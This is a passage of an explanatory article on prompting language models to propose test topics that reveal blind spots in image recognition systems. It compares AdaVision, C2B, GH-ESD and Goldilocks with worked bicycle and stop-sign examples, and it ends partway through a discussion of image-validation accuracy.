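# Using language models to suggest test topics for finding blind spots in image recognition systems

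## What is a blind spot, and why ask a language model where to look?

An image recognition system is a program that takes a picture and reports what is in it. Classifiers give the whole picture a single name, while object detectors draw a box around each thing they find and name it. In 2022, people testing the object detector that Google sells through its Cloud Vision service found that it missed stop signs partly covered by snow. They were using AdaVision, a testing tool in which a language model suggests kinds of pictures to try. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues built the tool and ran the study, which they describe in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022).

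The detector was a respectable product, with an average precision between 0.7 and 0.8 (1 is perfect) for stop signs and bicycles on OpenImages, a public test collection. The scoring rule also favored the detector, because a picture counted as a failure only if the detector found none of the stop signs in it. Covered signs remain a problem for cars on the road, as Menon (2026) told car buyers in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*.

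### Terms and the formal definition

In the stop sign case, the *target model* (the system under test) is Google's detector, and the *label* (the category it should recognise) is "stop sign". A *topic* is a short description of a kind of picture, such as "stop sign partly covered by snow", that testers use to collect images. A *test* is one image together with the answer the target model should give. Some of the collected images will be *off-topic*, meaning they don't show what the topic describes. Testers discard these because errors on them don't show how the model performs on the topic. The *failure rate* of a topic is the share of the remaining images that the target model gets wrong. If a tester collects 50 pictures, discards 10 as off-topic and finds that the detector misses the sign in 12 of the other 40, the failure rate is 30%.

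Whether 30% is bad depends on how the detector does the rest of the time. A *blind spot* is a topic whose failure rate is well above the usual one. Gao and colleagues call it a bug (other papers say error slice, or bias) and write the condition like this:

E[test fails | image drawn from topic t] ≫ E[test fails | image drawn from all images]

E is the expected value, which for a test that either passes or fails is the long-run share of failures. The sign ≫ means "much greater than", without specifying how much greater.

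Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, use a narrower baseline, the failure rate on ordinary images of the same label. This *baseline failure rate* is the better comparison. If a detector misses a third of all stop signs and a third of the snowy ones, it has a problem with stop signs in general, and snow doesn't make it worse.

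Wiles and colleagues' own results show that the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. They tested ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on computer-generated pictures. It was wrong on 0.48% of pictures of a fly and 4.11% of pictures of a fly on a flower, about nine times the rate. But it got 8% of flies wrong in real photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for testing classifiers. Compared with that figure, flies on flowers would look easier than normal. They suspect that the generator draws rather canonical flies. The topic and the baseline therefore need to come from the same source of images for the comparison to be meaningful.

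Most researchers pick a threshold for how far above the baseline counts as "well above". Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, required a gap of ten percentage points in accuracy when they built their test cases. By that standard the fly on the flower, with a gap of 3.6 points, is not a blind spot. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, object that fixed thresholds are hard to choose because error rates vary so much from one pattern to another. There is probably no right number. Missing a stop sign is more serious than mistaking a fly for a bee, so it seems reasonable to worry about a smaller gap for stop signs.

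### Why average accuracy hides blind spots

Failures in rare conditions barely change an average score. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) evaluated a traffic-sign detector on 221,068 driving sequences from a Qualcomm dataset that spans more than 60 countries. Of these sequences, 2,046 have heavy snow and one has hail. If every sequence counted equally, a system that failed on all the heavy-snow sequences would lose less than one percentage point overall. A well-known German benchmark for the same task is much smaller, with 852 annotated signs. At the same rate, about eight of them would be in heavy snow.

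The detector that Lazar and colleagues built missed a smaller share of signs in heavy snow than in clear weather (0.27% against 0.52%). It combines a camera with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, so the result is only weak evidence about camera-only systems. But it shows that even a plausible guess about what is difficult needs testing. The weather tag would not have settled the stop sign case either, because "heavy snow" describes the weather during the drive, and snow can cling to a sign on a clear day.

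Often nobody has recorded the condition under which a model fails. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some relied on the presence of a chest drain, a device doctors typically use in treatment, so they often went wrong on patients without one, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. The hospital's data may not record whether a drain is visible, in which case breaking down the results by recorded fields would not show that accuracy is lower for patients without one.

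Another difficulty is that strong target models leave few errors to study. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs under 1,000 labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all of it and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. The best classifier they tried scored 91.4% on the corrected labels, and 96.9% on the 28,685 photographs that show only one category and whose original label was correct. The second score means fewer than 900 mistakes across 1,000 labels, or less than one per label on average, which is too few to reveal a pattern within a label.

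Many apparent errors are also caused by wrong labels in the dataset. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, collected the 1,892 ImageNet photographs that all of 66 classifiers got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 204 of the 1,892 (11%) had a correct label and showed a single labelled object. This is an extreme selection, and wrong labels were less common among the photographs that one ResNet-50 got wrong, at 28%. Some apparent errors are real failures, though these are sparse. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), expert reviewers examined every remaining mistake of two leading models and classed about 40% as major errors, of a sort that most people would not make.

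*Slice discovery*, the approach behind Domino, groups similar examples in a labelled dataset and looks for groups where a trained model makes many errors. It can only find failures on the kinds of images the dataset contains, so if no photograph shows a stop sign with snow on it, slice discovery can't show whether the model fails on snowy stop signs. Someone has to think of snow first and then collect the pictures.

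### From AdaTest to AdaVision

The idea of giving that first job to a language model came from testing text systems. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool for testing programs that process language, such as those that judge whether a sentence is positive, neutral or negative. The tester starts with a handful of sentences and their correct answers. AdaTest puts about seven of these into a prompt for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, and generates between 25 and 150 new ones. It runs them through the program being tested and shows the tester the most likely failures first. The tester keeps the sensible ones and sorts them into topics, and AdaTest uses them to build the next prompt. One early finding was that a commercial Microsoft system rated "I am a racial minority" as negative.

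Combining people and language models makes sense because they have different weaknesses. GPT-3 could write hundreds of tests in the time a person needs for a few, but many were invalid. For instance, it proposed that "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, which a tester can immediately see is wrong. People writing tests unaided are slow, and the quality of their tests depends heavily on their expertise and imagination.

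In a trial with ten experts, AdaTest users found about five times as many failures per minute as users of CheckList, an earlier tool in which people write the tests from templates. In another trial, 24 people with no technical background found about ten times as many failures with AdaTest as when they typed their own sentences. Both trials compare whole tools, so neither isolates the language model's contribution. Ribeiro and Lundberg attribute most of the non-experts' gain to the language model's automatic search for failures, together with the rounds of feedback.

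Ribeiro and Lundberg then worked with Gao and Ilharco to extend the method to images. GPT-3 had written the tests themselves in AdaTest, but it produced only text, so in AdaVision it writes topics and the pictures come from elsewhere. The stated reason is again to save human effort. Judging pictures is easy, but Gao and colleagues found that people struggle to think up new topics, even for a single label such as "stop sign". Since a person reviews the suggestions and ignores the useless ones, the list can contain any number of bad ideas as long as it also contains the good ones. GPT-3 is long out of date, but this part of the argument does not depend on it.

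### The procedure in five steps

The details differ from one system to the next, but the general procedure goes as follows.

1. **List topics.** The tester gives a language model a label and asks for unusual places, appearances and conditions in which the thing might turn up.
2. **Obtain images.** For each topic, the tester searches a large collection of pictures or has a text-to-image generator make new ones.
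3. **Run the target model** on every image and record its answers.
4. **Judge the answers.** Each test passes or fails, or the image is off-topic. In AdaVision a person judges a small number, and a simple classifier trained on those judgements sorts the rest so that likely failures come first.
5. **Keep or refine the topic.** If the failure rate is well above the baseline, the tester keeps the topic as a blind spot. If not, the tester drops it or narrows it ("stop sign in winter" might become "stop sign with snow over the lettering") and goes back to step 2, or asks the language model for more topics.

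An error in step 2 or step 4 directly affects the measured failure rate. If a picture of some other red sign is mistakenly accepted as a stop sign, the detector is counted as failing when it correctly reports no stop sign.

### How a description finds or makes a picture

Step 2 needs a way to get from words to images. AdaVision uses OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a list of the same length. During training, it took 32,768 pairs at a time and scored every picture against every text in the batch by cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and measures how nearly they point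 the same way (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). The training procedure then adjusted both encoders to raise the scores of the true pairs and lower the scores of all the other combinations.

After enough of this training, the arrows for a phrase and a photograph that fits it tend to point in similar directions, which makes search possible. AdaVision encodes the topic and searches LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images with text, for the pictures whose arrows are closest to the topic's. The pictures don't need to be tagged "snow" to be found. The matching is approximate, though. Gao and colleagues report that it gets worse as descriptions grow more complex, particularly when the descriptions relate several things to one another. They also expect it to do poorly on specialised material such as medical or satellite images.

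CLIP is an early *vision-language model*, a model that handles images and text together. Later ones can also answer questions about a picture. Zhang and colleagues use one of these to check whether part of an image fits a topic. They ask it a yes-or-no question and turn the relative strength of "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1.

A *text-to-image generator* makes a new picture from a written description. The best-known generators of 2022 (DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion) all work by removing noise. In training, the program adds noise, or random speckle, to a captioned picture, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, using the description to guide each step. Wiles and colleagues began their descriptions with "a realistic photograph of" to discourage drawings.

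Generated images are useful because they can be produced in large numbers. Wiles and colleagues generated 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats, more than any photo archive could have supplied, to find twenty that ResNet-50 mistook for snow leopards. But the pictures are synthetic, so a strange mistake may come from an unrealistic picture rather than a blind spot in the system.

### Topics from knowledge and topics from data

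Topics can also come from a dataset or from the target model's observed errors, in which case they are *data-driven*. For example, Wiles and colleagues had another model write captions for the pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, then tested whether ResNet-50 failed more often than usual on new pictures made from those captions. A topic is *knowledge-driven* when a language model proposes it from general knowledge, without having seen the target model's errors or data.

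Zhang and colleagues at Apple draw test topics from both a language model's general knowledge and captions of the actual images. For bicycle detection, a language model given only a short description of the task might suggest "bicycle at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground". The captions supply further topics, because general knowledge doesn't cover every oddity of a particular dataset. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a more automated method, in which an AI agent runs the experiments itself. The agent can look at the 15 ImageNet pictures on which a classifier is most confident, generate new ones, and edit one detail at a time to see whether the confidence changes.

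## How is a language model prompted to list topics for a label?

### AdaVision: ten short requests

Gao and colleagues wrote ten prompt templates for AdaVision. Each is a short request in plain English that begins "List some" and has a gap for the label. For a bicycle, the first reads "List some unexpected places to see a bicycle". None of the templates mentions image recognition, so nothing in the prompts indicated that GPT-3's answers would be used as tests.

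The templates cover five kinds of topic. The bicycle topics in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Kind of topic | What the templates ask for | Illustrative topics for "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| Context | places to find one; unexpected places to see one | bicycle at the bottom of a canal |
| Appearance | types you wouldn't normally see; unexpected colours; artistic representations | penny-farthing; all-white bicycle; cartoon of a bicycle |
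| Viewing condition | dramatic conditions for a photograph; conditions that make it hard to see | bicycle in a lightning storm; bicycle half buried in snow |
| Look-alike | things of the same shape; things that people can make look like one | pair of round spectacles; bent wire with two loops |
| Co-occurring object | other things you usually find with one | bicycle next to a helmet |

Snow was a useful test topic for bicycles as well as stop signs. Testers in the AdaVision study found that Google's detector missed bicycles partly covered by snow, though a tester, rather than GPT-3, may have suggested the topic.

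The target model passes if it reports a bicycle when shown one in a canal, but fails if it reports a bicycle when shown only a look-alike, such as a pair of spectacles. Objects that often appear with bicycles, such as helmets, can be used in both kinds of test, because a tester can show them with or without a bicycle. One classifier in the study tended to report a microwave in pictures of kitchen worktops, even if there was no microwave in the picture.

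Once GPT-3 has answered the templates, AdaVision builds a second prompt from those answers and any topics on which the tester has already found that the target model often fails. GPT-3 then suggests similar topics. AdaVision puts the topics with the highest failure rates last, because GPT-3 tended to give extra weight to the text nearest the end of its prompt. If "bicycle half buried in snow" had the highest failure rate so far, it would be the final example, and GPT-3 might continue with "bicycle covered in fallen leaves". The tester can also replace the label in the original templates with a topic, for example to ask for unexpected places to see a folding bicycle. From this point on, the topics are no longer purely knowledge-driven, because they depend on what the target model got wrong.

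These prompts don't prevent GPT-3 from suggesting topics unrelated to the label, so the tester picks out the useful suggestions and ignores the rest. Of the 34 participants who used the suggestions, 24 said they were helpful for exploring.

### GELDA and C2B: attributes, then values

Missing topics are hard to notice in a flat list. A reader may see twenty suggestions about places and not notice that there are none about weather. A hierarchy makes such gaps easier to see, because the language model first names attributes (weather, lighting, colour) and then lists values for each (such as rain, snow and fog for weather).

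In *GELDA*, an early example, Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan (2023) wanted to know what image collections contain, such as how many of the cars in a collection are brand new. They first asked GPT-3.5 for a chosen number of attribute categories that visually distinguish pictures with a given caption, such as "a photo of a bicycle". They then asked for examples within each category. Finally, they asked whether those examples were physical objects, and used the answer to choose which vision model would detect them in the images.

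They had also tried asking for attributes directly and found that the answers covered visual concepts poorly, though they give no figures for this. To decide how long the lists should be, they compared them with attributes that people had already labelled in collections of clothes, faces and birds. Longer lists recovered more of the human labels but became repetitive. Ten categories with five examples each gave a good balance. For clothes and faces, once there were ten categories, adding examples to each one recovered very few extra labels.

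GELDA's lists are less suited to finding blind spots. For cars, the "location" category listed a parking lot, a city street, a garage, a highway and a gas station. These are normal places for a car, so they reasonably answer a query about what distinguishes pictures of cars, but they don't help much with finding mistakes. Kabra and colleagues also ran each query several times and kept the most frequent answers, which makes the lists more stable. A tester looking for blind spots might prefer to keep the rare answers, since people are more likely to have already thought of the frequent ones.

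Guimard, D’Incà and colleagues (2025), in *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, used a similar hierarchy to look for failures. Their system, C2B, needs only a written description of the task and the names of the labels. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, does the writing. For a bicycle, the steps might go like this (the outputs are illustrative):

1. Llama receives the task description, the label and a request to think about what could affect the target model's performance. The request mentions spurious correlations, meaning features that merely tend to accompany a label, as roads accompany bicycles. Llama returns attributes with their values, such as "lighting: daylight, dusk, night" and "setting: street, forest, indoors".
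2. From the task description, Llama writes a general opening for captions, such as "A photo of".
3. Llama takes one attribute at a time and writes a caption for each value: "A photo of a bicycle in daylight", "A photo of a bicycle at dusk", "A photo of a bicycle at night".

Step 1 runs separately for each label because labels have different weaknesses. For example, tail colour might matter for a bird but not for a bicycle, which has no tail. Step 3 exists because a fixed pattern, such as "an image of a [label] with [value]", would ignore the details of the task and could bring back the wrong pictures. For example, it could produce "an image of a bicycle with night".

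The values matter for the scoring as well, because C2B compares each value with the others under the same attribute:

score(value) = accuracy on that value − average accuracy on the attribute's other values

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of bicycles in daylight, 80% at dusk and 55% at night. Night then scores 55 − 85 = −30 percentage points, where 85 is the average for daylight and dusk. Because the other listed values serve as the baseline, the score depends on which values the language model lists. If Llama had listed only "night" and "dense fog", both might score close to zero even if the classifier failed on most of those pictures.

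The instructions for step 3 keep the label intact by requiring every caption to combine it with the value and add nothing else. They also rule out negation, so a caption has to describe an "empty street" instead of a "street without cars". But these rules can't correct a bad attribute from step 1. For several labels, including toaster, shield and lighthouse, Llama proposed the attribute "object presence", with "absent" as one of its values. A classifier will do badly at finding a toaster in pictures that don't contain one, and Guimard and colleagues acknowledge that such attributes aren't biases. They suggest adding a filter.

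### GH-ESD: failure hypotheses in full sentences

Relations between things are hard to express as attributes and values. One of C2B's attributes for a minibus is "occlusion", with the values "occluded" and "unoccluded", which don't specify what is in front of the minibus. This omission could matter a lot for a bicycle, since a rider hides different parts of it than a hedge does.

GH-ESD, the Apple method first posted in December 2025, prompts the model for complete descriptions instead. Zhang and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro a long set of standing instructions, which cast it as an expert in failure analysis and list factors to consider: the object's attributes and interactions, the background, image quality, the environment, the camera, and edge cases. They then add a short task description. For a bicycle detector, they ask when the detector might mistake other objects for a bicycle, when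 it might miss a bicycle, and when it might label a bicycle as something else.

The output is a nested list in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. Under each factor come failure patterns, and each pattern has a title, an explanation and a set of phrases. Every phrase carries one of two types:

- A "search" phrase is specific enough to find images with. An illustrative example is "bicycle mostly hidden behind its rider". These phrases become the knowledge-driven topics.
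- A "cluster" phrase names something that varies, such as "things people carry on bicycles". A vision-language model then describes real images from the dataset with that attribute in mind, and a language model turns the descriptions into further topics. Those topics are data-driven.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether full descriptions work better than combinations of tags. They compared both with 21 groups of detection failures, which three computer vision researchers had defined after studying the errors of several models. GH-ESD, which writes full descriptions, produced 102 of them, few enough for a person to read. Of these, 74% matched one of the groups, and together they covered 90% of the groups. HiBug2, which combines tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded", produced 3,666 combinations, of which 36% matched, and they covered 71% of the groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's descriptions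 and judged the matches, so its judgements may have favoured wording like its own.

The same benchmark roughly shows how much general knowledge contributes. For each group of failures, Zhang and colleagues took the ten examples that best fitted the closest topic and measured the fraction that belonged to the group. On average, knowledge-driven topics alone scored 0.62, data-driven topics alone scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73. The benchmark consists of everyday things like cars, faces, books and umbrellas, which appear often in a language model's training text. General knowledge might help less with factory parts or tissue samples.

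Two of the 21 groups concern bicycles. One contains bicycles seen from the front or back while someone rides or pushes them. The topic "bicycle partially occluded by a person" fitted this group well, with eight of its ten examples belonging to the group. The other group contains strollers that detectors mistook for bicycles. The closest topic was "folding bicycle", and only two of its ten examples belonged. Although the prompt includes a direct question about what might pass for a bicycle, it didn't lead to a good description of this mistake.

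### Goldilocks: ten captions with the label locked

The most recent of the four designs keeps the tightest hold on the label. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) wanted pictures that differ visibly from a standard test set while still clearly showing the same object. They start from a plain caption, "a photo of a bicycle", and have GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, return ten edited versions per call. Each version changes the caption along one of three axes:

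- *Subject* adds another thing to the scene, as in "a photo of a bicycle with a heron on the handlebars".
- *Adjective* changes how the object itself looks, as in "a photo of a moss-covered bicycle".
- *Context* changes the setting, weather or time of day, as in "a photo of a bicycle on a frozen lake".

These captions are illustrative. Each axis must appear at least three times among the ten, so the split is always four, three and three. The axes correspond to weaknesses that earlier researchers found in image classifiers, which can make errors when unexpected objects appear, rely too much on surface texture, or use the background instead of the object itself.

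The label must appear in every caption exactly as written. The prompt forbids synonyms, broader terms ("vehicle") and substitutes, and a separate word check enforces the rule. The language model also returns the added element on its own ("on a frozen lake"), so it is easy to keep when a later round adds another. Sivakumar and colleagues also ban changes of style. AdaVision's template for artistic representations would break this rule, since a cartoon of a bicycle differs in style from a photograph. Other benchmarks already cover cartoons and sketches.

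A second language model then filters out implausible captions by their *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is:

PPL(caption) = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wordᵢ | the words before it))

Here n is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words), and p is the probability that the second model gives to each one. A perplexity of 80 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely ones. Only captions that score below 80 are kept. The choice of scoring model hardly affects the results. Average accuracy on the first round of pictures stayed between 73.6% and 74.2% with Llama 3.1 8B, the much older GPT-2 or a small Qwen model.

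Perplexity measures whether a sentence reads naturally, which is a loose guide to whether the scene could exist. One published caption puts a dragonfly among "tiny orbiting planets", although the prompt calls for physically plausible edits. The prompt's example of a good answer is an object in a neon spacesuit. It isn't clear that the target model's failures on pictures like these should worry anyone. Including the label in the caption doesn't guarantee that the object will appear in the picture, so an object detector checks each image afterwards.

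Sivakumar and colleagues compared the three axes in a test based on 268 photographs. Adding a subject lowered accuracy the most, by almost as much as using all three axes together. Changing the adjective or context had smaller effects. Some of the accuracy lost to added subjects was probably due to competition between two correct names, since many classifiers give only one name per picture. If a picture shows a bicycle under a hot-air balloon, for example, "balloon" is a reasonable answer. A hot-air balloon was the most common addition among the edits that were hardest for all six classifiers.

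### The same bicycle in three later designs

The next table sorts bicycle topics from the three later designs into the same five kinds as before. Zhang and colleagues report the topics marked †, and the rest are illustrative.

| Kind of topic | C2B | GH-ESD | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | a photo of a bicycle in a forest | bicycle hanging from a garage ceiling | a photo of a bicycle on a frozen lake |
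| Appearance | a photo of a red bicycle | folding bicycle† | a photo of a moss-covered bicycle |
| Viewing condition | a photo of a bicycle at dusk | bicycle at night† | a photo of a bicycle in dense fog |
| Look-alike | none | moped seen from the side | none |
| Co-occurring object | a photo of a bicycle with a basket | bicycle partially occluded by a person† | a photo of a bicycle with a heron on the handlebars |

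The two cells are empty because C2B and Goldilocks keep the label correct by requiring every caption to contain the labeled object, such as a bicycle, so no caption can describe something that merely resembles one. These methods can therefore find bicycles that the target model misses, but they have no deliberate way to find things that it wrongly calls bicycles. This is a serious gap for detectors. In nine of the 21 groups of detection failures that Zhang and colleagues used, the detector mistook one thing for another, for example a red traffic sign for a stop sign. AdaVision and GH-ESD can find such cases because they prompt for look-alikes directly, but someone has to record for each topic whether the right answer is "bicycle" or "no bicycle".

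The prompts also differ in how much information they give the language model about the task. AdaVision's templates supply only the label, C2B adds a description of the task, and GH-ESD specifies the types of error a detector can make. Goldilocks describes the task as stress-testing but gives little information about the target model. A fuller description should produce more relevant topics, though none of these papers isolates its effect. AdaVision and Goldilocks return flat lists, but Goldilocks requires a minimum number of topics from each axis, so the list can't consist of ten variations on the weather. C2B and GH-ESD return hierarchies, which take more work to process but make it easier to check what the list covers.

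### How much does the choice of language model matter?

The supplement to *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* compares three small models on the same prompt: Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Microsoft's Phi-3 (14 billion).

| Model | Attributes per label | Values per label | Seconds per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 6.2 | 23.2 | 12.7 |
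| Llama 3.1 | 9.7 | 28.7 | 8.7 |
| Phi-3 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 3.7 |

The figures are averages over the ImageNet labels. Guimard and colleagues found the three sets of proposals fairly similar, and chose Llama because they judged, without a measured score, that its suggestions seemed slightly more relevant. The published samples for the label "smiling" in photographs of faces are also similar, with all three models listing lighting, age and facial expression. Listing facial expression is a mistake, because a smile is a facial expression and the label can't be a hidden influence on itself.

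Larger models may make fewer errors of this sort. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) asked Llama models for kinds of everyday things. The 8-billion-parameter model gave valid answers 62% of the time, compared with 82% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The study was in Italian and was not about testing vision models.

Guimard and colleagues also checked how many known weaknesses Llama's lists contained. They used two image collections in which people had labelled extra attributes, one of celebrity faces and one of ImageNet photographs. They counted an attribute as a known weakness if it changed the classifier's accuracy by more than five percentage points. Llama's lists contained about 29% of the known weaknesses for the faces and about 33% for the ImageNet photographs.

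Those percentages depend heavily on what counts as the same attribute. A program compared the wording of each proposal with the wording of each human label and required a similarity of at least 0.9. When Guimard and colleagues relaxed this to 0.8, C2B missed few enough of the known weaknesses, for any reason, to imply that Llama's lists contained at least 40% of them for faces and 57% for ImageNet. They consider 0.8 too loose because it lets through too many false matches. A small model's list, from a single prompt, probably contains between a third and a half of the weaknesses that people had thought to label.

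Zhang and colleagues tried three language models in GH-ESD and concluded that the choice makes little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.69, GPT-4o 0.68 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.67. But they ran this comparison on NICO++, a collection of animals, plants and vehicles in six contexts, where the blind spots come from unusual pairings of object and context. The task description in their prompt names all six contexts: dim lighting, outdoor, grass, rock, autumn and water. This left little for the models to supply, so near-equal scores are to be expected. The result doesn't show that the three models would do equally well if given only the word "bicycle".

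*LADDER* (2024), a data-driven method, used four language models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, to propose why a classifier went wrong. All four identified the main biases but emphasised different attributes. If the same is true of knowledge-driven topics, a tester would gain something by pooling the lists of two or three models.

There is less evidence about the wording of prompts. Guimard and colleagues warn that the proposals are sensitive to wording, but they tested only one version. None of these works tests two of the four designs on the same label and target model, so the reasons to choose one over another come mostly from how they work. For a detector that raises false alarms, AdaVision's or GH-ESD's questions about look-alikes are the obvious place to start. Goldilocks suits a tester who wants thousands of images without reading every caption.

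## How does a topic become a set of valid test images?

Testing a topic such as "bicycle on a frozen lake" requires pictures that show both a bicycle and a frozen lake. A tester can search for existing photographs, generate new pictures, or edit photographs that already show a bicycle. All of these methods produce some pictures that don't match the description, which can make a good detector look bad or hide a real blind spot.

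### Searching for photographs

AdaVision begins with a plain CLIP search of LAION-5B, using the topic's embedding (the list of numbers from CLIP's text encoder). If the detector is right about most of the results, the tester has to look through many successes to find each failure. Once the tester has judged a few pictures, AdaVision therefore looks for more pictures like the failures. Gao and colleagues describe each round as follows:

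1. AdaVision picks up to three earlier on-topic pictures at random. Confident mistakes by the target model have the highest chance of selection, and confident correct answers have almost none.
2. It averages the embeddings of these pictures, using random weights. Call the result q_i.
3. It mixes q_i with the topic's own embedding, q_t, to make a new query q.
4. It fetches the pictures closest to q and drops any that are nearly identical to earlier ones.

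Step 3 uses a formula called spherical interpolation:

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] × q_i + [sin(λα) / sin α] × q_t

Here α is the angle between the two embeddings, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The embeddings are like two arrows from the centre of a globe to its surface. The formula puts the tip of the new arrow on the shortest path along the surface between their tips, a fraction λ of the way from the failures to the topic. If the arrows are 80° apart and λ is 0.25, the weights are 0.88 and 0.35, and the new arrow lies 20° from the failures and 60° from the topic. Suppose the topic is "bicycle in winter" and the detector has missed two bicycles half buried in snow. The next search will probably return more half-buried bicycles and fewer clean ones on snowy streets.

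Gao and colleagues compared this method with searching by the topic's words alone. They used 12 broad topics, such as "a photo of a stop sign on the road", and one of the researchers labelled the top 100 pictures from each method. The mixed queries found significantly more failures once there were a few earlier failures to build on.

A tester can't use these pictures to estimate a failure rate, because the search favoured pictures that resemble failures. To get one, Gao and colleagues ran a new search with only the topic's words and went down the results until they had 50 on-topic pictures, leaving out any that their testers had already seen.

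### What happened to LAION-5B

LAION-5B contains links to images and their captions, but not the images themselves. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that about 1,000 of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION, the non-profit that published the dataset, took it down on 19 December (LAION, 2023). On 30 August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links (LAION, 2024). Researchers can get it through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, if they state their affiliation and agree to conditions. Hugging Face has disabled a copy of the original and directs visitors to the new version.

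The links alone can't be searched by CLIP embedding. In January 2023, *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023) announced a public search page for LAION-5B and a downloadable index that people could run themselves. The index seems to have gone offline too, judging by a question on its Hugging Face page about when it would be back. A team that wants to repeat AdaVision's searches will probably have to download images and build its own index. The cleaned list also contains nothing collected after September 2022, so it is a poor source of images of anything that has appeared on the roads since then.

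### How often does a search find the right thing?

For C2B, Guimard and colleagues used CLIP to search Conceptual 12M, a collection of 12 million captioned pictures, and used Bing to search the web. C2B takes 20 pictures for each caption it searches for and assumes that they all match, so it counts every picture returned for "a photo of a bicycle at night" as a bicycle at night.

To find out how often this is true, Guimard and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, questions about the pictures. The table shows the share of pictures that matched, according to LLaVA.

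| Task and source | Label matches | Attribute matches | Both match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Bing | 78% | 60% | 46% |
| Faces, Conceptual 12M | 68% | 64% | 42% |
| Objects, Bing | 89% | 49% | 43% |
| Objects, Conceptual 12M | 78% | 50% | 38% |

Fewer than half of the pictures matched both parts of the caption. For objects, the search usually found the right object in the wrong condition. Guimard and colleagues also searched the collections that the classifiers normally handle, and the share of full matches was about the same (47% for faces and 40% for objects). The low figures are therefore not simply due to web pictures differing from the classifiers' usual ones.

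The exact percentages are doubtful because LLaVA is unreliable at detecting attributes. On ImageNet photographs with known answers, it named the object correctly 85% of the time. But when Guimard and colleagues asked about attributes that were absent, it wrongly answered yes about 70% of the time. It did better on faces, where it correctly identified roughly three quarters of both the present and the absent attributes.

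Some of C2B's results seem to come from pictures that don't show the intended subject. C2B reports, among its strongest findings for ResNet-50, that the classifier does badly on Norwich terriers in sharp focus and well on blurred ones. Blur seems unlikely to make a dog easier to recognise. It seems more likely that the search for "sharp focus" returned pictures of other breeds, or of something other than a dog.

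### Drawing pictures from the description

An image generator can draw a bicycle on a frozen lake even if nobody has ever photographed one. But it can leave out part of the description, or draw a version of the scene that rarely occurs in the real world.

Wiles and colleagues ran into several such problems in 2022 with Imagen, Google's image generator. They asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side and got a picture with the lemon but no visible saltshaker. In a sample of 100 pictures, about 9% of the crayfish were blue, compared with about one in 10,000 real crayfish. Words with two meanings can also cause trouble. A "walking stick", for example, can be a cane or an insect. Wiles and colleagues put a broader category after each label, as in "fly (insect)", which helps.

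With unambiguous prompts, Imagen drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time. ResNet-50's baseline failure rates on generated Persian cats, flies and crayfish were lower, all under 1%. When a target model is this accurate, a small share of wrong pictures could account for most of its apparent failures.

Descriptions with unusual additions are probably harder to draw than plain ones. In 2026, Sivakumar and colleagues checked pictures drawn for Goldilocks by SDXL, an open image generator released in 2023. OWL-ViT, a detector that can look for any object named in words, normally screens these pictures. For this check, they generated the pictures without it so that they could compare its results with people's answers. Seven people looked at about 100 pictures each, 699 in all, and answered whether the labelled object was there.

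The people and the detector agreed on 521 pictures. The detector accepted 79 pictures in which people didn't see the object, and rejected 99 in which they did. Sivakumar and colleagues sum this up with a figure of 84%, which they call recall in one place and precision in another. Recall is the share of pictures containing the object that the detector accepted. Precision is the share of accepted pictures that contain the object. The two readings imply different things about how useful the detector is:

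| | If 84% is precision | If 84% is recall |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, object present | about 415 | about 520 |
| Accepted, object missing | 79 | 79 |
| Rejected, object present | 99 | 99 |
| Rejected, object missing | about 106 | about 1 |
| Object missing before the check | 26% | 11% |
| Object missing after the check | 16% | 13% |

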